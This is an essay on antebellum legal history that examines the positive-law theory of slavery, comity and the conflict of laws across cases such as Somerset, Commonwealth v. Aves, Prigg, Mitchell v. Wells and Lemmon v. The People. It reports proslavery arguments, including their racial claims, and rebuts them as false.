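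A legislature's approval makes an odious practice lawful but no less odious. Mansfield, for example, applied the Corporation Act even though he thought persecution unreasonable. If approval removed the odium, judges could stop reading slave laws strictly once the first slave statute passed, and could fill gaps in a slave code as freely as they fill gaps in the law of sales. Spooner leaned towards the view that no legislature could make slavery lawful. He granted only for the sake of argument that it had a constitutional existence before the Revolution, "so far as it is possible that crime can have such an existence". On that view, there would be no valid law of slavery to confine to its own territory. The positive-law theory therefore depends on an uncomfortable compromise, in which a Virginia judge enforces the slave code while believing it unjust, and adds nothing to it.

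### Cobb's denial

In an 1858 treatise on the law of slavery, the Georgia lawyer Thomas Cobb attacked the premise that slavery is contrary to natural right, though he could have argued only that all property is conventional. He traced the premise to *Somerset* and regretted that even learned judges in the slave states had repeated it. Cobb had reported the decisions of his state's supreme court and owned more than twenty slaves. Finkelman (1999), in *Thomas R.R. Cobb and the Law of Negro Slavery*, ranks him as the most significant proslavery legal scholar.

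Cobb cited Hobbes, who thought war the natural condition of mankind, Aristotle, who thought some men were slaves by nature, and the example of red ants, which capture black ants and make them work. The arguments from war and from ants would justify enslaving anyone a stronger neighbour could catch, which Cobb did not believe. He conceded that enslaving one's physical, intellectual and moral equals is contrary to the law of nature, because it promotes neither their happiness nor their perfection. He argued that slavery was consistent with natural law only if it improved the enslaved people and made them happier than liberty would. He then asserted that black people were inferior and lived better under white masters.

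Cobb's whole defence depends on that last assertion about race, which is false. Without it, American slavery would be wrong by his own rule. Finkelman shows how little evidence Cobb had for the assertion. Cobb knew nothing of African history and invented a past in which the slaves of the ancient world were largely black. He also contradicted himself by describing black people as both naturally dishonest and remarkably faithful.

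The dispute affected who bore the burden of proof in court. If Cobb was right, a judge had no reason to presume that a black person was free. Southern courts already presumed that a black person was a slave. Virginia's highest court adopted this presumption in 1806, and by the decades before the Civil War every slave state except Delaware had done the same. Mansfield had required the master to produce a law, but under this presumption a black person had to prove that he was free.

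Some opponents of slavery argued from its results. In *The Barbarism of Slavery* (1860), Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts compared the slave states with the free states. The slave states had more land (851,448 square miles against 612,597) and greater natural advantages, and he tried to show that slavery had blighted them in every respect. Such a comparison measures a region's prosperity more than the welfare of its slaves, which was Cobb's test. Sumner did not depend on it, because he thought the terms of slave law were enough to condemn it.

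The better reply is that natural right does not depend on welfare. Marshall had based his argument on a man's right to the fruits of his labour, which a master takes however well he feeds his slaves. Pennsylvania's legislators had taken a similar view in their 1780 law for gradual emancipation, writing that slavery deprived people of blessings to which they were entitled by nature and separated husbands from wives and parents from children. Cobb's test also left the master to judge whether his slaves were happy, and Somerset's escape suggests that a master could be wrong.

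## Why a foreign title to a person stopped at the border

Even a judge who thought slavery contrary to natural right could, out of comity, let a visiting master keep his slave. Courts routinely gave effect to foreign marriages, contracts and inheritances, so a court that refused a slaveholder had to explain why his title was different. That required a theory of why courts gave effect to foreign law at all.

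### Huber's axioms and Story's comity

English and American lawyers took their theory largely from Ulrich Huber, a Dutch jurist who published a short tract on the subject in the late 1600s. Huber began with three axioms:

1. A state's laws have force inside its borders and not beyond them.
2. Everyone inside those borders, whether settled or passing through, is subject to those laws.
3. Out of comity, rulers let rights acquired under another government keep their force everywhere, so far as this does not prejudice their own government or its citizens.

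Mansfield adopted Huber's principle in *Robinson v. Bland* (1760), twelve years before *Somerset* (*Joseph Story and the Comity of Nations*, Transnational Litigation Blog, 2022). Early American judges also followed Huber.

Joseph Story, the justice who had decided *La Jeune Eugenie*, built his *Commentaries on the Conflict of Laws* (1834) on these axioms. On his account, no state's law operates in another state by its own authority, so French law has effect in a Boston court only as far as Massachusetts allows. He wrote that no nation has to enforce doctrines that it finds morally or politically "incompatible with its own safety or happiness".

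Some jurists had argued that states owed one another this recognition as a moral duty. Story answered that any such duty was like the duty of charity, which nobody can demand as a right. He imagined a country that forbids its subjects to make contracts before they are twenty-five, even abroad, and another that lets anyone contract at twenty-one. If a young man from the first makes a contract in the second, neither country has a better right to apply its rule everywhere. Story still expected states to apply foreign law generously, because refusing would be inconvenient and each state wanted the same treatment in return.

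He treated slavery as a settled exception. He reported that foreign jurists and courts agreed to give no effect to a person's slavery unless the law of the place where the person now was also recognised it. He found this rule in England, Scotland and France, and had no doubt that the common law of the American free states contained it too. A royal edict of 1716 had relaxed the French rule by letting colonists bring slaves to France for religious instruction or to learn a trade. If the colonists neglected the edict's formalities, their slaves became free.

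Eight years later, Story stated the exception for the Supreme Court in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Margaret Morgan had fled from Maryland to Pennsylvania in 1832. Edward Prigg, her owner's agent, took her back in 1837 along with her children, one of them born in Pennsylvania. He had not obtained the certificate that Pennsylvania law required, and a court there convicted him of kidnapping. Story said that the law of nations did not require a state to recognise the enslaved status of foreign slaves found in its territory, and that a state which did so acted out of comity. In a sentence that other judges quoted, he called slavery "a mere municipal regulation", founded on territorial laws and limited to the territory where they applied. He cited *Somerset* as authority.

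Story used this to explain why the Constitution required the states to return fugitive slaves. Without that agreed exception, he reasoned, any free state could have freed every runaway who reached it. He then overturned Prigg's conviction, so the sentence was first used in a slave catcher's favor. Finkelman (1994) argues in *Story Telling on the Supreme Court* that the decision left northern states without the legal means to stop the kidnapping of free black people. The sentence was also useful to the other side. In *Anderson v. Poindexter*, Ohio's highest court quoted it while denying that any rule of international law could interfere with Ohio's own constitution on slavery.

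The legal historian Alan Watson argues that Story misread Huber. According to Watson, Huber thought of comity as a legal obligation from the *ius gentium*, the part of Roman law that the Romans believed all peoples shared. The obligation had narrow exceptions. A court could refuse a foreign rule if someone had left the court's territory on purpose to escape its law, if the rule would upset the legal priority between transactions, or if the rule was so revolting that other nations rejected it as well. Watson traces the looser American version to *Saul v. His Creditors* (1827), in which a Louisiana judge named Porter held that a state could prefer its own law whenever the foreign law would harm its people. The New York jurist James Kent adopted Porter's view, and Story took it up believing he was following Huber.

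If Watson is right, Huber's rule would have favoured freedom in some cases and slavery in others. Watson points out that it would have required Missouri to treat Dred Scott as free, because Scott's owner had taken him to live in Illinois, where the law freed him. Missouri's courts had decided a series of cases that way. But Watson also concludes that slavery was not revolting in Huber's sense, since too many states practised it. A Massachusetts court that strictly followed Huber on this reading would have had trouble refusing a Louisiana master's claim. It might have relied on the second axiom, since a slave in Boston is subject to Massachusetts law like everyone else there. Under Story's comity, the court could easily refuse, but a slave state could just as easily refuse to recognise someone's freedom.

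### The child in Boston

Shaw applied this reasoning in *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), which concerned a child named Med whom Thomas Aves was keeping for Mr and Mrs Slater of New Orleans. Their lawyers claimed only that Slater could keep Med during his visit to Boston and take her with him when he left, not that he could sell her there or use an owner's other powers. Shaw had thought that Massachusetts courts had already settled the point, but he found no reported decision.

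Shaw began by accepting that the Slaters had a valid title in Louisiana. He reasoned that because slavery was not contrary to the law of nations, a Massachusetts court could not declare void what Louisiana had made lawful within its own borders.

The Slaters' best argument was the maxim that movable property follows its owner, so that a traveller who owns a watch at home still owns it in Boston. If Louisiana law had made Med movable property, it seemed to follow that she was Slater's in Boston too. Shaw replied that if the maxim covered whatever any state chose to call property, the slave law of one state would extend to every place where its citizens took their slaves. He concluded that the maxim covers only commodities that are property "everywhere, and by all nations". It does not cover people, because many countries do not allow anyone to own a person.

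Louisiana had declared slaves to be property. In Shaw's view, a state may order its courts to apply the rules about goods to slaves. An owner can then sell a slave, a creditor can seize one for a debt, and the owner can sue in trover if someone else keeps the slave. But Shaw called it "a perversion of terms" to say that such a law makes people into property generally. The law only determines which rules that state's courts use, so it has no effect where those courts have no authority. Med had been subject to those rules in New Orleans, but they did not apply to her in Boston.

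Massachusetts could still have respected the Slaters' title as a favour. Shaw refused because he thought that if he recognised the title at all, any slaveholder could bring slaves to Boston and use an owner's powers over them for as long as he liked, provided he did not settle there. Other states had set a limit by statute. Pennsylvania's emancipation act of 1780, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Prigg*, let travellers keep their domestic slaves in the state for up to six months. Shaw had no such statute to apply, and if he had invented a grace period himself, he would have been making slave law by his own reasoning, which Mansfield had said no judge could do.

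Shaw then explained in what sense Med was free. Everyone who enters Massachusetts is subject to its laws and protected by them. Slaves whose masters bring them there become free, he wrote, "not so much because any alteration is made in their status" as because no law permits anyone to hold them or remove them by force, and several laws forbid it. This applies the claim about silence to people brought across a border. The Slaters, like Steuart in England, could not produce a local law that supported them. Since Med was too young to decide for herself where to go, Shaw placed her in temporary custody until a probate judge could appoint a guardian.

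He gave no opinion about a master who crossed a free state on his way to another slave state. Such a journey was more likely to pass through New York than Massachusetts. In 1852 a Virginian named Lemmon landed eight slaves in New York, intending to put them on another ship to Texas. Judge Paine freed them, holding that slavery could exist in the state only in the case of fugitives (Historical Society of the New York Courts, *The People v. Lemmon*, 2019). New York had let visitors keep slaves there for up to nine months until it repealed that permission in 1841.

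The case went to New York's highest court in 1860. The argument against Lemmon, printed in the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Reports of Cases* (2019), was that a court may apply comity only because it presumes that its own government consents, and it cannot presume this once the legislature has refused. On this argument, if the Constitution did not say otherwise, even a runaway would be free on reaching a free state because no law there made him a slave, whether or not the state had prohibited slavery. The court upheld Paine's order.

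### Whether the title ended or only slept

Two English judges had described slavery in much the same way twelve years before Shaw did, in the King's Bench case *Forbes v Cochrane and Cockburn* (1824). A British merchant who owned a cotton plantation in East Florida, then Spanish territory, had sued two admirals. In February 1815, near the end of Britain's war with the United States, dozens of his slaves escaped in one night, and by the next day they were on a British warship off the coast of Georgia. Admiral Cockburn let the merchant try to persuade them to return. They refused, saying that they were now free, and Cockburn would not force them off the ship. The navy took them to Bermuda. A jury valued the merchant's loss at £3,800 but left the question of law to the court, which decided for the admirals.

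Justice Holroyd reasoned that English law did not regard slavery as a right under the law of nature, so the merchant could claim only under Florida law, and his right ended at Florida's border. Holroyd called slavery a law *in invitum*, one that binds a person against his will. Once a slave left the territory where that law applied and came under another power's protection, the master's right ended, provided the protector had done nothing wrong. Justice Best said that a master who wanted to keep his slaves should "attach them to him by affection, or make fast the bars of their prison". He thought the fugitives had become free the moment they boarded a British warship outside Spanish waters.

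Shaw quoted both judges with approval, although his own account of freedom was weaker than Best's. Best said that people who crossed the limit had broken their chains, while Shaw thought their status had not really changed. A slave who gave up the protection of Massachusetts and went home with her master would therefore apparently be a slave again. Sir William Scott had decided this in the case of the slave Grace, who came from the West Indies to England and later went back voluntarily. On this view the master's title is suspended at the border and can take effect again if the slave returns.

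Louisiana's courts had taken the opposite view. They held that a slave whose owner took her to live in a free state became free at once, and that every other state should treat her as free. In one case they added that an owner could never again enslave someone whom another country's law had freed. They saw no injustice to the owner, because he had chosen to go there.

Shaw's account fits the logic of comity better, since neither Massachusetts nor Louisiana could change the other's law. But it gave freed people very little security, because anyone who was free only where no slave law applied had to stay in such a place to remain free. The Louisiana rule protected them better, but only as long as a slave state's courts were willing to respect a free state's law.

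### Three lawsuits by one owner

Under the doctrine, slaveholders could still sue in free courts, and those courts could enforce some transactions in slaves. Suppose a New Orleans planter came to a Boston court in 1840 with three complaints. He had brought an enslaved girl to Boston as his servant, and a local family was sheltering her. He had sold another slave in New Orleans for $800, and the buyer had moved to Boston without paying his note. A Boston captain had stopped the planter's ship on the high seas and carried off ten slaves. On Shaw's principles, the planter would fail to recover the girl but would win the other two suits.

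He loses the first for the same reason the Slaters did. To give him the girl, the court would have to use force against someone in Boston whom Massachusetts law protected, and no Massachusetts law allowed that.

Shaw himself used the second suit as an example. If someone sued in Massachusetts on a note made in New Orleans, the debtor could not avoid liability by showing that the note was for the price of a slave. The law of the place where a contract was made generally decided whether it was valid, and this contract was lawful in New Orleans. Mansfield had made the same distinction during *Somerset*. According to Lofft's report, he said that a contract for the sale of a slave was good in England, but that it made a very material difference when the slave himself was before the court.

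Later courts followed this rule even after slavery had become far more disreputable. In *Santos v Illidge* (1860), an English appeal court let a Brazilian buyer sue English sellers who had failed to deliver slaves under a contract made in Brazil. Parliament had forbidden British subjects to trade in slaves, but the judges held that its acts did not cover this sale, which was lawful in Brazil. In *Osborn v. Nicholson* (1871), the United States Supreme Court enforced a note for $1,300 that a buyer in Arkansas had given for a slave in March 1861, although the Thirteenth Amendment had since abolished slavery.

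Chief Justice Salmon Chase dissented in *Osborn*, relying on the positive-law theory. He argued that contracts to buy and sell people were contrary to natural justice, so only positive law had ever supported them, and that the amendment had abolished that law. The majority answered in effect that the sale was complete while the law still stood. The majority's answer is better if the theory concerns only the power to hold a person, because a seller who sues for money is not asking anyone to hold the slave. Chase's is better if the theory covers everything that depends on treating a person as goods. Mansfield and Shaw had both chosen the narrower version, so Chase was extending the doctrine.

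Shaw relied on *Madrazo v. Willes* (1820) for the third suit. A British subject had wrongfully captured a Spanish ship with three hundred slaves aboard, and the ship's owner sued him in England. At the trial, Chief Justice Abbott doubted whether an English court could award damages for the slaves, since Parliament had declared the slave trade contrary to justice and humanity. He had the ship and the slaves valued separately. The full court allowed the owner to recover the value of both. The judges held that Parliament's condemnation bound only British subjects, and Spanish law permitted a Spaniard to trade in slaves between Spain and Africa.

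The merchant in *Forbes* had also sued for money, and he lost. Shaw thought the two decisions were consistent. The defendant in *Madrazo* had wrongfully seized a ship, whereas the admirals in *Forbes* had only received people who came to them and had declined to drive them out. Under that distinction, the planter in the example would have no claim against the Boston family for sheltering the girl, but he could recover the value of the ten slaves from the captain who had boarded his ship.

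The planter's third claim is harder to support than Madrazo's because of the ship he used. Madrazo's ship was under Spanish law on the open sea, but the planter's ship came from New Orleans and flew the American flag. If Giddings was right about the *Creole*, the ten people were already free when the captain met them. Shaw said that a wrong done to a slaveholder on the high seas deserved a remedy, but he did not ask which government's law applied on board.

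Weinberg (2001), a scholar of the conflict of laws, objects to the whole approach. She argues that a court cannot apply seriously immoral law neutrally, as if it were "holding one's nose and looking in the other direction". The objection is strongest against the damages for the captured slaves. To calculate the damages, an English court had to accept that three hundred people had a market price and that the man who bought them had suffered a loss. The rule would also make a captain pay for people he seized in order to free them. The objection has less force against the note, because the buyer had already received what he agreed to pay for, and a refusal would have left him with both the money and the benefit of the slave's work. Story's comity allowed a state to refuse foreign law on moral grounds, so it did not oblige a court to enforce either claim. Judges chose to enforce them because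 they valued certainty in trade and peace between nations.

### Ohio's freedom in a Mississippi court

Slave states could likewise decline, as a matter of comity, to recognize freedom granted elsewhere. In 1846 Edward Wells of Madison County, Mississippi, took Nancy Wells, his daughter and slave, to Ohio and freed her there. According to his executor, she came back after about eighteen months and lived in his house as a servant. Wells died in 1848, leaving her a watch, a bed and $3,000. The executor refused to pay, arguing that she was still a slave and could not receive property under a will. She moved to Cincinnati around 1851 and sued from there in 1857. The trial court found for her, but Mississippi's highest court reversed.

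Justice Harris reasoned in *Mitchell v. Wells* (1859) that Ohio's law did not operate in Mississippi *proprio vigore*, "by its own force". Shaw had used the same phrase about Louisiana's law in Massachusetts. Harris therefore held that Nancy Wells came to court with "no vested right, but as a suppliant", asking for a favour that the state could withdraw even while her suit was pending. He repeatedly quoted Story for the principle that each nation judges for itself which foreign laws would harm it, and even cited *Aves* as authority that comity rests in a judge's discretion.

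The rest of Harris's opinion was about Mississippi's policy. He relied on a series of statutes against emancipation, the latest passed in 1857, and on the state's history, its climate and soil, and the habits of its white citizens. He concluded that Mississippi opposed the freeing of its slaves anywhere. He asked whether comity would oblige the state to accept a chimpanzee if Ohio chose to make one a citizen. That comparison depended on the same false assertion of black inferiority as Cobb's treatise, which he quoted at length.

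Justice Handy dissented. He too considered emancipation an evil, but he thought that only the legislature could turn that opinion into law. The statutes barred owners from freeing slaves by will and freed people from moving to Mississippi, but they did not bar a free woman in Ohio from claiming money. The court had recognised such claims as recently as 1858. Until the legislature forbade them, Handy argued, friendly states should presume that comity applies, as the United States Supreme Court had said in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839). He warned that under Harris's rule someone could kidnap a free black person from another state and keep him in Mississippi, and the victim would have no remedy.

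Two years before, in *Dred Scott*, Justice Samuel Nelson had written that each state's legislature or courts would decide whether a slave who had lived on free soil was still free when he returned. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny had criticised this kind of reasoning in 1849. He thought that a foreign right that depended on generosity would be uncertain and temporary, and Nancy Wells's right turned out to be both. The Transnational Litigation Blog replies that a state can adopt comity as a fixed rule, even though no international law compels it to. Handy wanted such a rule, one that held until the legislature changed it.

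Comity alone cannot distinguish Nancy Wells's case from Med's, since in both a court refused to let another state's law decide a person's status. The cases differ on whether slavery is contrary to natural right. If it is, neither Med nor Nancy Wells needed a free state to grant her freedom. Med was free unless some Massachusetts law allowed the Slaters to hold her, and Nancy Wells, whose owner had given up his claim, was free unless Mississippi law enslaved her again. Harris could reach his result only by starting from the opposite premise. He adopted Cobb's view that slavery could be introduced without legislation, and he relied on Mississippi's presumption that a black person was a slave.

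A supporter of the positive-law theory would have to concede that Mississippi could pass a statute cancelling freedom granted elsewhere, at least for people inside the state. But Mansfield had called slavery "odious," which meant that a court should require such a statute to be clear, and Handy had gone through the statutes one by one without finding one. Under Harris's own principle that a state's law has no force beyond its borders, he could keep the $3,000 from Nancy Wells, but his judgment could not make her a slave in Cincinnati.

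## The reply that all property is local

Shaw in Massachusetts and Harris in Mississippi agreed that a master's right came from the law of his own state. A slaveholder could accept this and still deny that property in slaves differed from other property, because the owner of a horse or a watch also depends on some state's law. Charles O'Conor, a New York lawyer, argued this for Juliet Lemmon and her husband, the Virginians whose slaves Judge Paine had freed in New York. The official report of the New York Court of Appeals' *Lemmon v. The People* (1860) prints his argument and the replies of his opponents, Joseph Blunt and William Evarts.

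### O'Conor's argument

O'Conor dismissed Mansfield's statement that only positive law could introduce slavery as a "bald inconsequential truism", because the same was true of anything that existing law did not yet recognise. For example, nobody could own a share in a company until some law provided for companies, and people do not think worse of shares for that reason. The rest of his argument about property has six steps.

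1. All law comes from society. A man living alone in a state of nature might make rules for himself, but they would not be law, so judges who speak of a "law of nature" are using a figure of speech.
2. Property therefore comes from agreement among people who live together. Nobody owns anything by nature.
3. Every title to movable goods begins in the municipal law of the place where the owner acquired them.
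4. That law has no force of its own anywhere else. When goods cross a border, the state they enter decides how far to recognise the owner's title.
5. Civilised nations all recognise such titles in practice, except where a state has specially forbidden some kind of property. The practice amounts to an agreement among them, and this agreement is all that property under the law of nations can mean.
6. A title to a slave begins and travels in the same way, so it is "no more local or peculiar than other property".

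On this account, Mrs Lemmon's watch and her slaves had the same legal status when they arrived in New York. Virginia law did not protect her title to either there, but New York's practice of recognising foreign titles covered both.

The third and fourth steps were orthodox, since Story had said the same about foreign law in general. The exception in the fifth step was awkward for O'Conor, because New York had legislated against slavery. He answered that the act of 1817 freed slaves whom a master brought "into" the state, not those he carried through it. He also pointed out that New York's own colonial law had allowed slavery. Judges had no power to repeal that law, he argued, so an owner who entered the state kept any right the legislature had not taken away.

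O'Conor supported his first step by arguing that a law of nature, if it existed, would bind every court and override every statute. Yet English judges had enforced contracts for the sale of slaves and awarded damages for their loss. He concluded that either slavery did not violate the law of nature or the law of nature had no force in an English court. This argument works against Spooner, who doubted that any legislature could make slavery lawful, but not against Mansfield, who presumed that people were free unless a clear statute made them slaves. That presumption decided cases without overriding any statute.

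### Whether a local law had created slavery

O'Conor accepted that some local law had to create each title. Other defenders of slavery denied this. Jefferson Davis, a Mississippi senator and later president of the Confederacy, said in his speech *The Oregon Bill* (1848) that slavery "is sustained but was not created by the local law" of the slave states. In *On the Subject of Slavery in the Territories* (1850), he called the claim that slave property was local a "pretext" for stripping it of federal protection.

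Davis's evidence was that slavery had existed in the colonies before the Union. That shows slavery was older than the Constitution, but the colonies had local law too, and slavery could have rested on it. In both speeches Davis also accepted that, without the Union, no state would have had to recognise a kind of property unknown to its own law. He therefore relied on the Constitution to make a master's title valid in other states.

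Judah Benjamin, a senator from Louisiana, argued in *Speech of Hon. J. P. Benjamin, of La* (1858) that slavery was the common law of all thirteen colonies when they declared independence. He noted that in 1662 the Crown gave one company a monopoly on supplying the colonies with 3,000 slaves a year. Parliament later opened the trade to other merchants and declared it "very advantageous to Great Britain". When South Carolina banned further imports in 1760, the Crown rejected the act and reprimanded the governor. In Benjamin's view, slavery was by then so general that a black person in any colony had to prove that someone had freed him, and the northern states became free only because they passed laws to abolish it.

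Britain did promote slavery in its colonies, but Benjamin got some of the details wrong. He told the Senate that Chief Justice Holt and nine other judges had certified "negroes are merchandise" soon after the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713, but Holt had died in 1710. He also said that every northern state had needed an abolition law, but Massachusetts never passed one. The larger problem for his argument is that he described slavery as "established by the statute law of England". Statutes are positive law by any definition, so his evidence supports the claim that slavery originates in positive law. Slavery laws in all thirteen colonies would make slavery common, but each master would still have held his slaves under a law.

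Benjamin also quoted the judgment in the case of the slave Grace, in which Sir William Scott, by then Lord Stowell, said that slavery in Antigua came from custom with the force of law. This was a good answer to senators who thought only a legislature could establish slavery, but it did not rebut Mansfield, who had probably counted long usage as positive law.

The boldest version of this reply came from Georgia's highest court. In 1848 Nancy Farmer of Greene County sued William Neal for $1,000. According to the court record summarised as *Petition #20684813*, she said that he had beaten and shot her slave Sam, who died soon afterwards. Georgia law made the victim of a felony wait for the criminal prosecution to end before suing for damages. Neal therefore argued that killing a slave was a felony at common law and that Farmer had sued too early. Farmer replied that it was not.

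In *Neal v. Farmer* (1851), the court agreed with Farmer. Nisbet reasoned that slavery like Georgia's had never existed under the common law of England. A medieval villein was still the king's subject, whom his lord could not lawfully kill or maim, and an African who reached England was free. The common law therefore had no rule about killing slaves, who had no legal protection until a legislature provided some, as Georgia's first did in 1770.

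The master's title, by contrast, came from purchase rather than statute. A Georgia planter bought from a slave trader, who had bought from the African captor, so the planter acquired whatever the captor had owned. According to Nisbet, the captor could sell his prisoner, give him away or kill him, and the usage of nations had turned that power into law. The master therefore needed no statute to own a slave, although the slave needed one to protect his life. Hargrave had argued for the opposite presumption in 1772.

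The weak point is the appeal to the usage of nations. Nisbet himself said that the law of nations tolerated the slave trade without requiring it, and that it would have justified slavery in England but had not created it there. If international toleration made nobody a slave in London, it is hard to see how it could have done so in Savannah. Georgia's trustees banned slaves until 1751, then passed an ordinance admitting them. Nisbet treated the ordinance as a licence to hold property that already existed elsewhere, but it looks much more like the local law he said was unnecessary.

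Nisbet's theory also contradicts that of Benjamin, who thought slavery was part of the common law that the colonists lived under, and cited English villeinage to show that the common law had once allowed white slavery too. Nisbet thought that slavery was not part of the common law and that villeins were not slaves.

### What depends on race

O'Conor relied on claims about race as well as the law of property. He told the New York court that black people could not sustain a civilised society without another race to govern them, that none had ever mastered a demanding art or science, and that whites deserved their labour in return for governing them. These claims were false. His evidence was mostly a hostile account of Haiti and his own assertion that no black person had ever risen above mediocrity.

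None of O'Conor's six steps mentions race, and the first four are no stronger or weaker without it. The false racial claims matter elsewhere. O'Conor had conceded that slavery must always be repugnant to justice among people "endowed by nature with mental and physical equality". That concession expresses a belief in natural right, which conflicts with his first step. Cobb had conceded almost the same thing. Without the false racial claims, the concession covers everyone, including the people the Lemmons had brought from Virginia.

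They also matter to the sixth step. If a title to a person remains valid across borders, as a title to a horse does, it should not matter who the person is. Blunt raised the cases of a Russian serf and a slave from the Barbary states of North Africa, whose corsairs had enslaved Europeans and Americans. On O'Conor's reasoning, a master passing through New York with either of them would have kept his title unless the legislature had specifically forbidden it. Few New Yorkers would have accepted this for a captured American sailor. O'Conor could avoid that result only by saying that slavery was proper for black people alone, and nothing in the law of movable goods supported that claim.

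### Property by nature and property by law

Shaw had rejected O'Conor's second step many years earlier. In the case of the child Med, he grouped property in general with marriage and parenthood, as relations that all peoples recognise and that municipal law regulates but does not create. He thought slavery was different because it existed only where a particular state had established it.

This reply proves less than it seems to. People everywhere recognise property of some kind, yet they disagree about what can be owned and how. Universal recognition is also an unreliable test of natural right. O'Conor observed that slavery in some form had existed in all ages, and a Roman judge who applied Shaw's test might have found that slavery was natural too. Shaw got the right result in 1836 partly because many nations had given up slavery by then.

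The New York judges upheld Paine's order by five votes to three without needing Shaw's view. Judge Denio, in the majority, accepted much of O'Conor's argument about property. He wrote that each state may decide what its law will treat as property and what nobody can own there. But if all property depends on the law of the state where it is, New York could decide that nobody there may own a person. Denio compared the Lemmons to visitors from a state that allowed lotteries, or interest above seven per cent. Such visitors could not expect New York's courts to enforce a contract of that kind made in New York, even if it was lawful at home. He added that if Virginia's law had still applied to Mrs Lemmon in New York, she could have kept slaves there for as long as she liked.

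Even Judge Clerke, the one dissenter who wrote at length, conceded that independent nations were free to treat slaves differently from other property. He would have let the Lemmons keep their slaves because he believed that the federal Constitution took this freedom away from the states.

### Horses, poems and fugitives

Benjamin had faced a similar objection in the Senate. Jacob Collamer of Vermont pointed out that when a horse strays from Delaware into Pennsylvania, its owner can fetch it, though no clause in the Constitution requires Pennsylvania to give horses back. The Constitution did need a clause about fugitive slaves, so Collamer argued that slaves could not be property like any other. Benjamin replied that Pennsylvania could abolish property in horses, and the Delaware man would then have no remedy either. He would be in the same position as the poet Tennyson, whose works American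 printers copied freely because American law did not protect English authors. In Benjamin's view, Tennyson still owned his poems and a master whose slave reached a free state still owned the slave, though both lacked a remedy.

The horse example supports O'Conor's fourth step, since title to any property depends on the law of the state it has entered. But Pennsylvania would have to pass a law to defeat a horse owner's title, whereas it needed no law to defeat a slave owner's. Tennyson's copyright is a closer parallel, because the lack of an American law protecting it was enough to leave him with nothing there. If slave property resembled a foreign copyright, however, it stopped at the border, as Collamer had said. To maintain that Tennyson was still the owner, Benjamin had to appeal to "principles of eternal justice", the kind of natural law that O'Conor thought was a figure of speech.

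O'Conor's fifth step also failed on the evidence. He said that civilised nations recognise one another's titles by general practice, and for horses and watches they did. But Blunt collected cases in which European courts had refused to recognise titles to slaves. In 1531 the high court at Mechlin, in the Low Countries, refused to surrender a fugitive slave to Spain. A Pole who had sold himself into slavery in Russia became free when he came to Holland. In the case most like the Lemmons', a Spanish merchant sailing to Genoa with a slave aboard stopped at Toulon, and the French declared the slave free. If the duty to recognise a title comes from international practice, there was no such duty for slaves.

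### Slave-state courts

Courts in the slave states had drawn the same distinction. In *Rankin v. Lydia* (1820), Lydia's owner had taken her from Kentucky to Indiana, where she lived for seven years before returning. Kentucky's highest court said that its judges admired general principles of liberty but would not be guided by them, and that Kentucky law plainly sanctioned slavery. But it also said that the master's right existed by positive law, "without foundation in the law of nature" or in the unwritten common law. The right had ended in Indiana, and the court could find no Kentucky law to revive it and would not create one by implication, so Lydia was free.

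The Kentucky judges stated the full positive-law theory here, though they had no wish to weaken slavery in their own state. Their statement also bears on O'Conor's charge that Mansfield had stated a truism. If every right depended equally on local law, the judges would have had no reason to contrast the right to hold slaves with rights founded on nature or the common law.

Louisiana had a similar rule about slaves taken to live in free states. In *Lunsford v. Coquillon* (1824), its highest court accepted that Ohio could dissolve the relation of master and slave in the case of a slave taken there from Kentucky. In 1840 a Virginia court held that a woman whose owner had taken her to Massachusetts and back was free, because Massachusetts law had freed her. O'Conor was thus asking New York to give Virginia's slave law more effect outside Virginia than Virginia's own court had given it.

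These decisions do not settle the Lemmons' case, since most of them concerned owners who had moved to a free state or stayed there for some time, and the Lemmons were only changing ships. The decisions were not permanent either, as Louisiana's legislature ended that state's rule in 1846. They still count heavily against the sixth step, because no court had ever held that a Kentucky horse stopped belonging to its owner after seven years in Indiana.

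### Why silence favours a person

Blunt told the New York court that if the state's laws were merely neutral, they would leave master and slave to their natural rights, and the slave would be free to walk away. O'Conor could have answered that neutrality would also leave a horse's owner unprotected, because any passer-by could take the horse. But a dispute over a horse is between two people who both want it, and a court can reasonably prefer the one who had it first. When a slave leaves, there may be no rival claimant, and the master is asking the court to act against the person he claims to own.

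A judge with no statute to apply must therefore decide whether that person counts as a party to the dispute or as the thing in dispute. O'Conor's first four steps do not help the judge decide, though O'Conor may well be right that every title, to a horse or to a slave, begins in some local law. The claims that a slave is free where the law is silent and that a master's title stops at the border both need the further premise that a person has a claim to himself that a horse lacks.

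Evarts thought that the two titles also differed in what they would require of New York. The state already had all the law that the owner of a horse could need. To uphold Mrs Lemmon's title, it would have to decide what happened if a slave resisted, if a slave had a child in New York, or if an owner killed a slave. Evarts exaggerated when he said that New York must accept the whole law of slavery or none of it, because before 1841 the state had tolerated visitors' slaves without adopting a slave code. But Judge Wright, who wrote the other majority opinion, pointed out that New York law had given those visitors no help in holding a slave who wanted to leave.

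Wright had no doubt that New York's legislature could free every slave within the state, but he would not say that it could enslave free inhabitants, because slavery was repugnant to natural justice. If property were only a matter of agreement, as O'Conor maintained, the legislature could have done either. Under O'Conor's first two steps, only existing law kept free people from being property.

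## From a rule about borders to a constitutional argument

The New York judges who freed the Lemmons' slaves could rely on an act of their own state's legislature. Congress made the law for the District of Columbia, the western territories and American ships on the high seas, under a Constitution that did not contain the word "slave". From the late 1830s antislavery lawyers argued that if slavery was local to the states that had established it, it could not lawfully exist where only national law applied.

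Most abolitionists conceded that Congress could not abolish slavery inside a state. In December 1838 the House of Representatives resolved, by 198 votes to 6, that the federal government had "no power whatever over the institution of slavery in the States". About five years later, according to the Congressional Globe, an opponent of abolition told the House that even the abolitionists' friends accepted this and disputed only whether Congress had power over slavery in the District of Columbia.

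### Weld on the District of Columbia

Theodore Weld, an organiser for the American Anti-Slavery Society, argued in 1838 that Congress could abolish slavery in the District of Columbia. He published the argument in the *New York Evening Post* under the name "Wythe", and the society reprinted it as a pamphlet. Slavery in the District had a basis in law, because when Congress took over its government in 1801, it kept Maryland's laws in force on the land Maryland had ceded and Virginia's on the other side of the river. Mansfield's rule that slavery cannot exist where the law is silent therefore freed nobody there.

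In *The power of Congress over the District of Columbia*, Weld argued instead that slavery was created by legislation and could be repealed by it. State legislatures had abolished slavery, so abolition was a normal use of legislative power. Because the Constitution gave Congress exclusive power to legislate for the District "in all cases whatsoever", Congress could abolish slavery there, as Pennsylvania's legislature had done in Pennsylvania.

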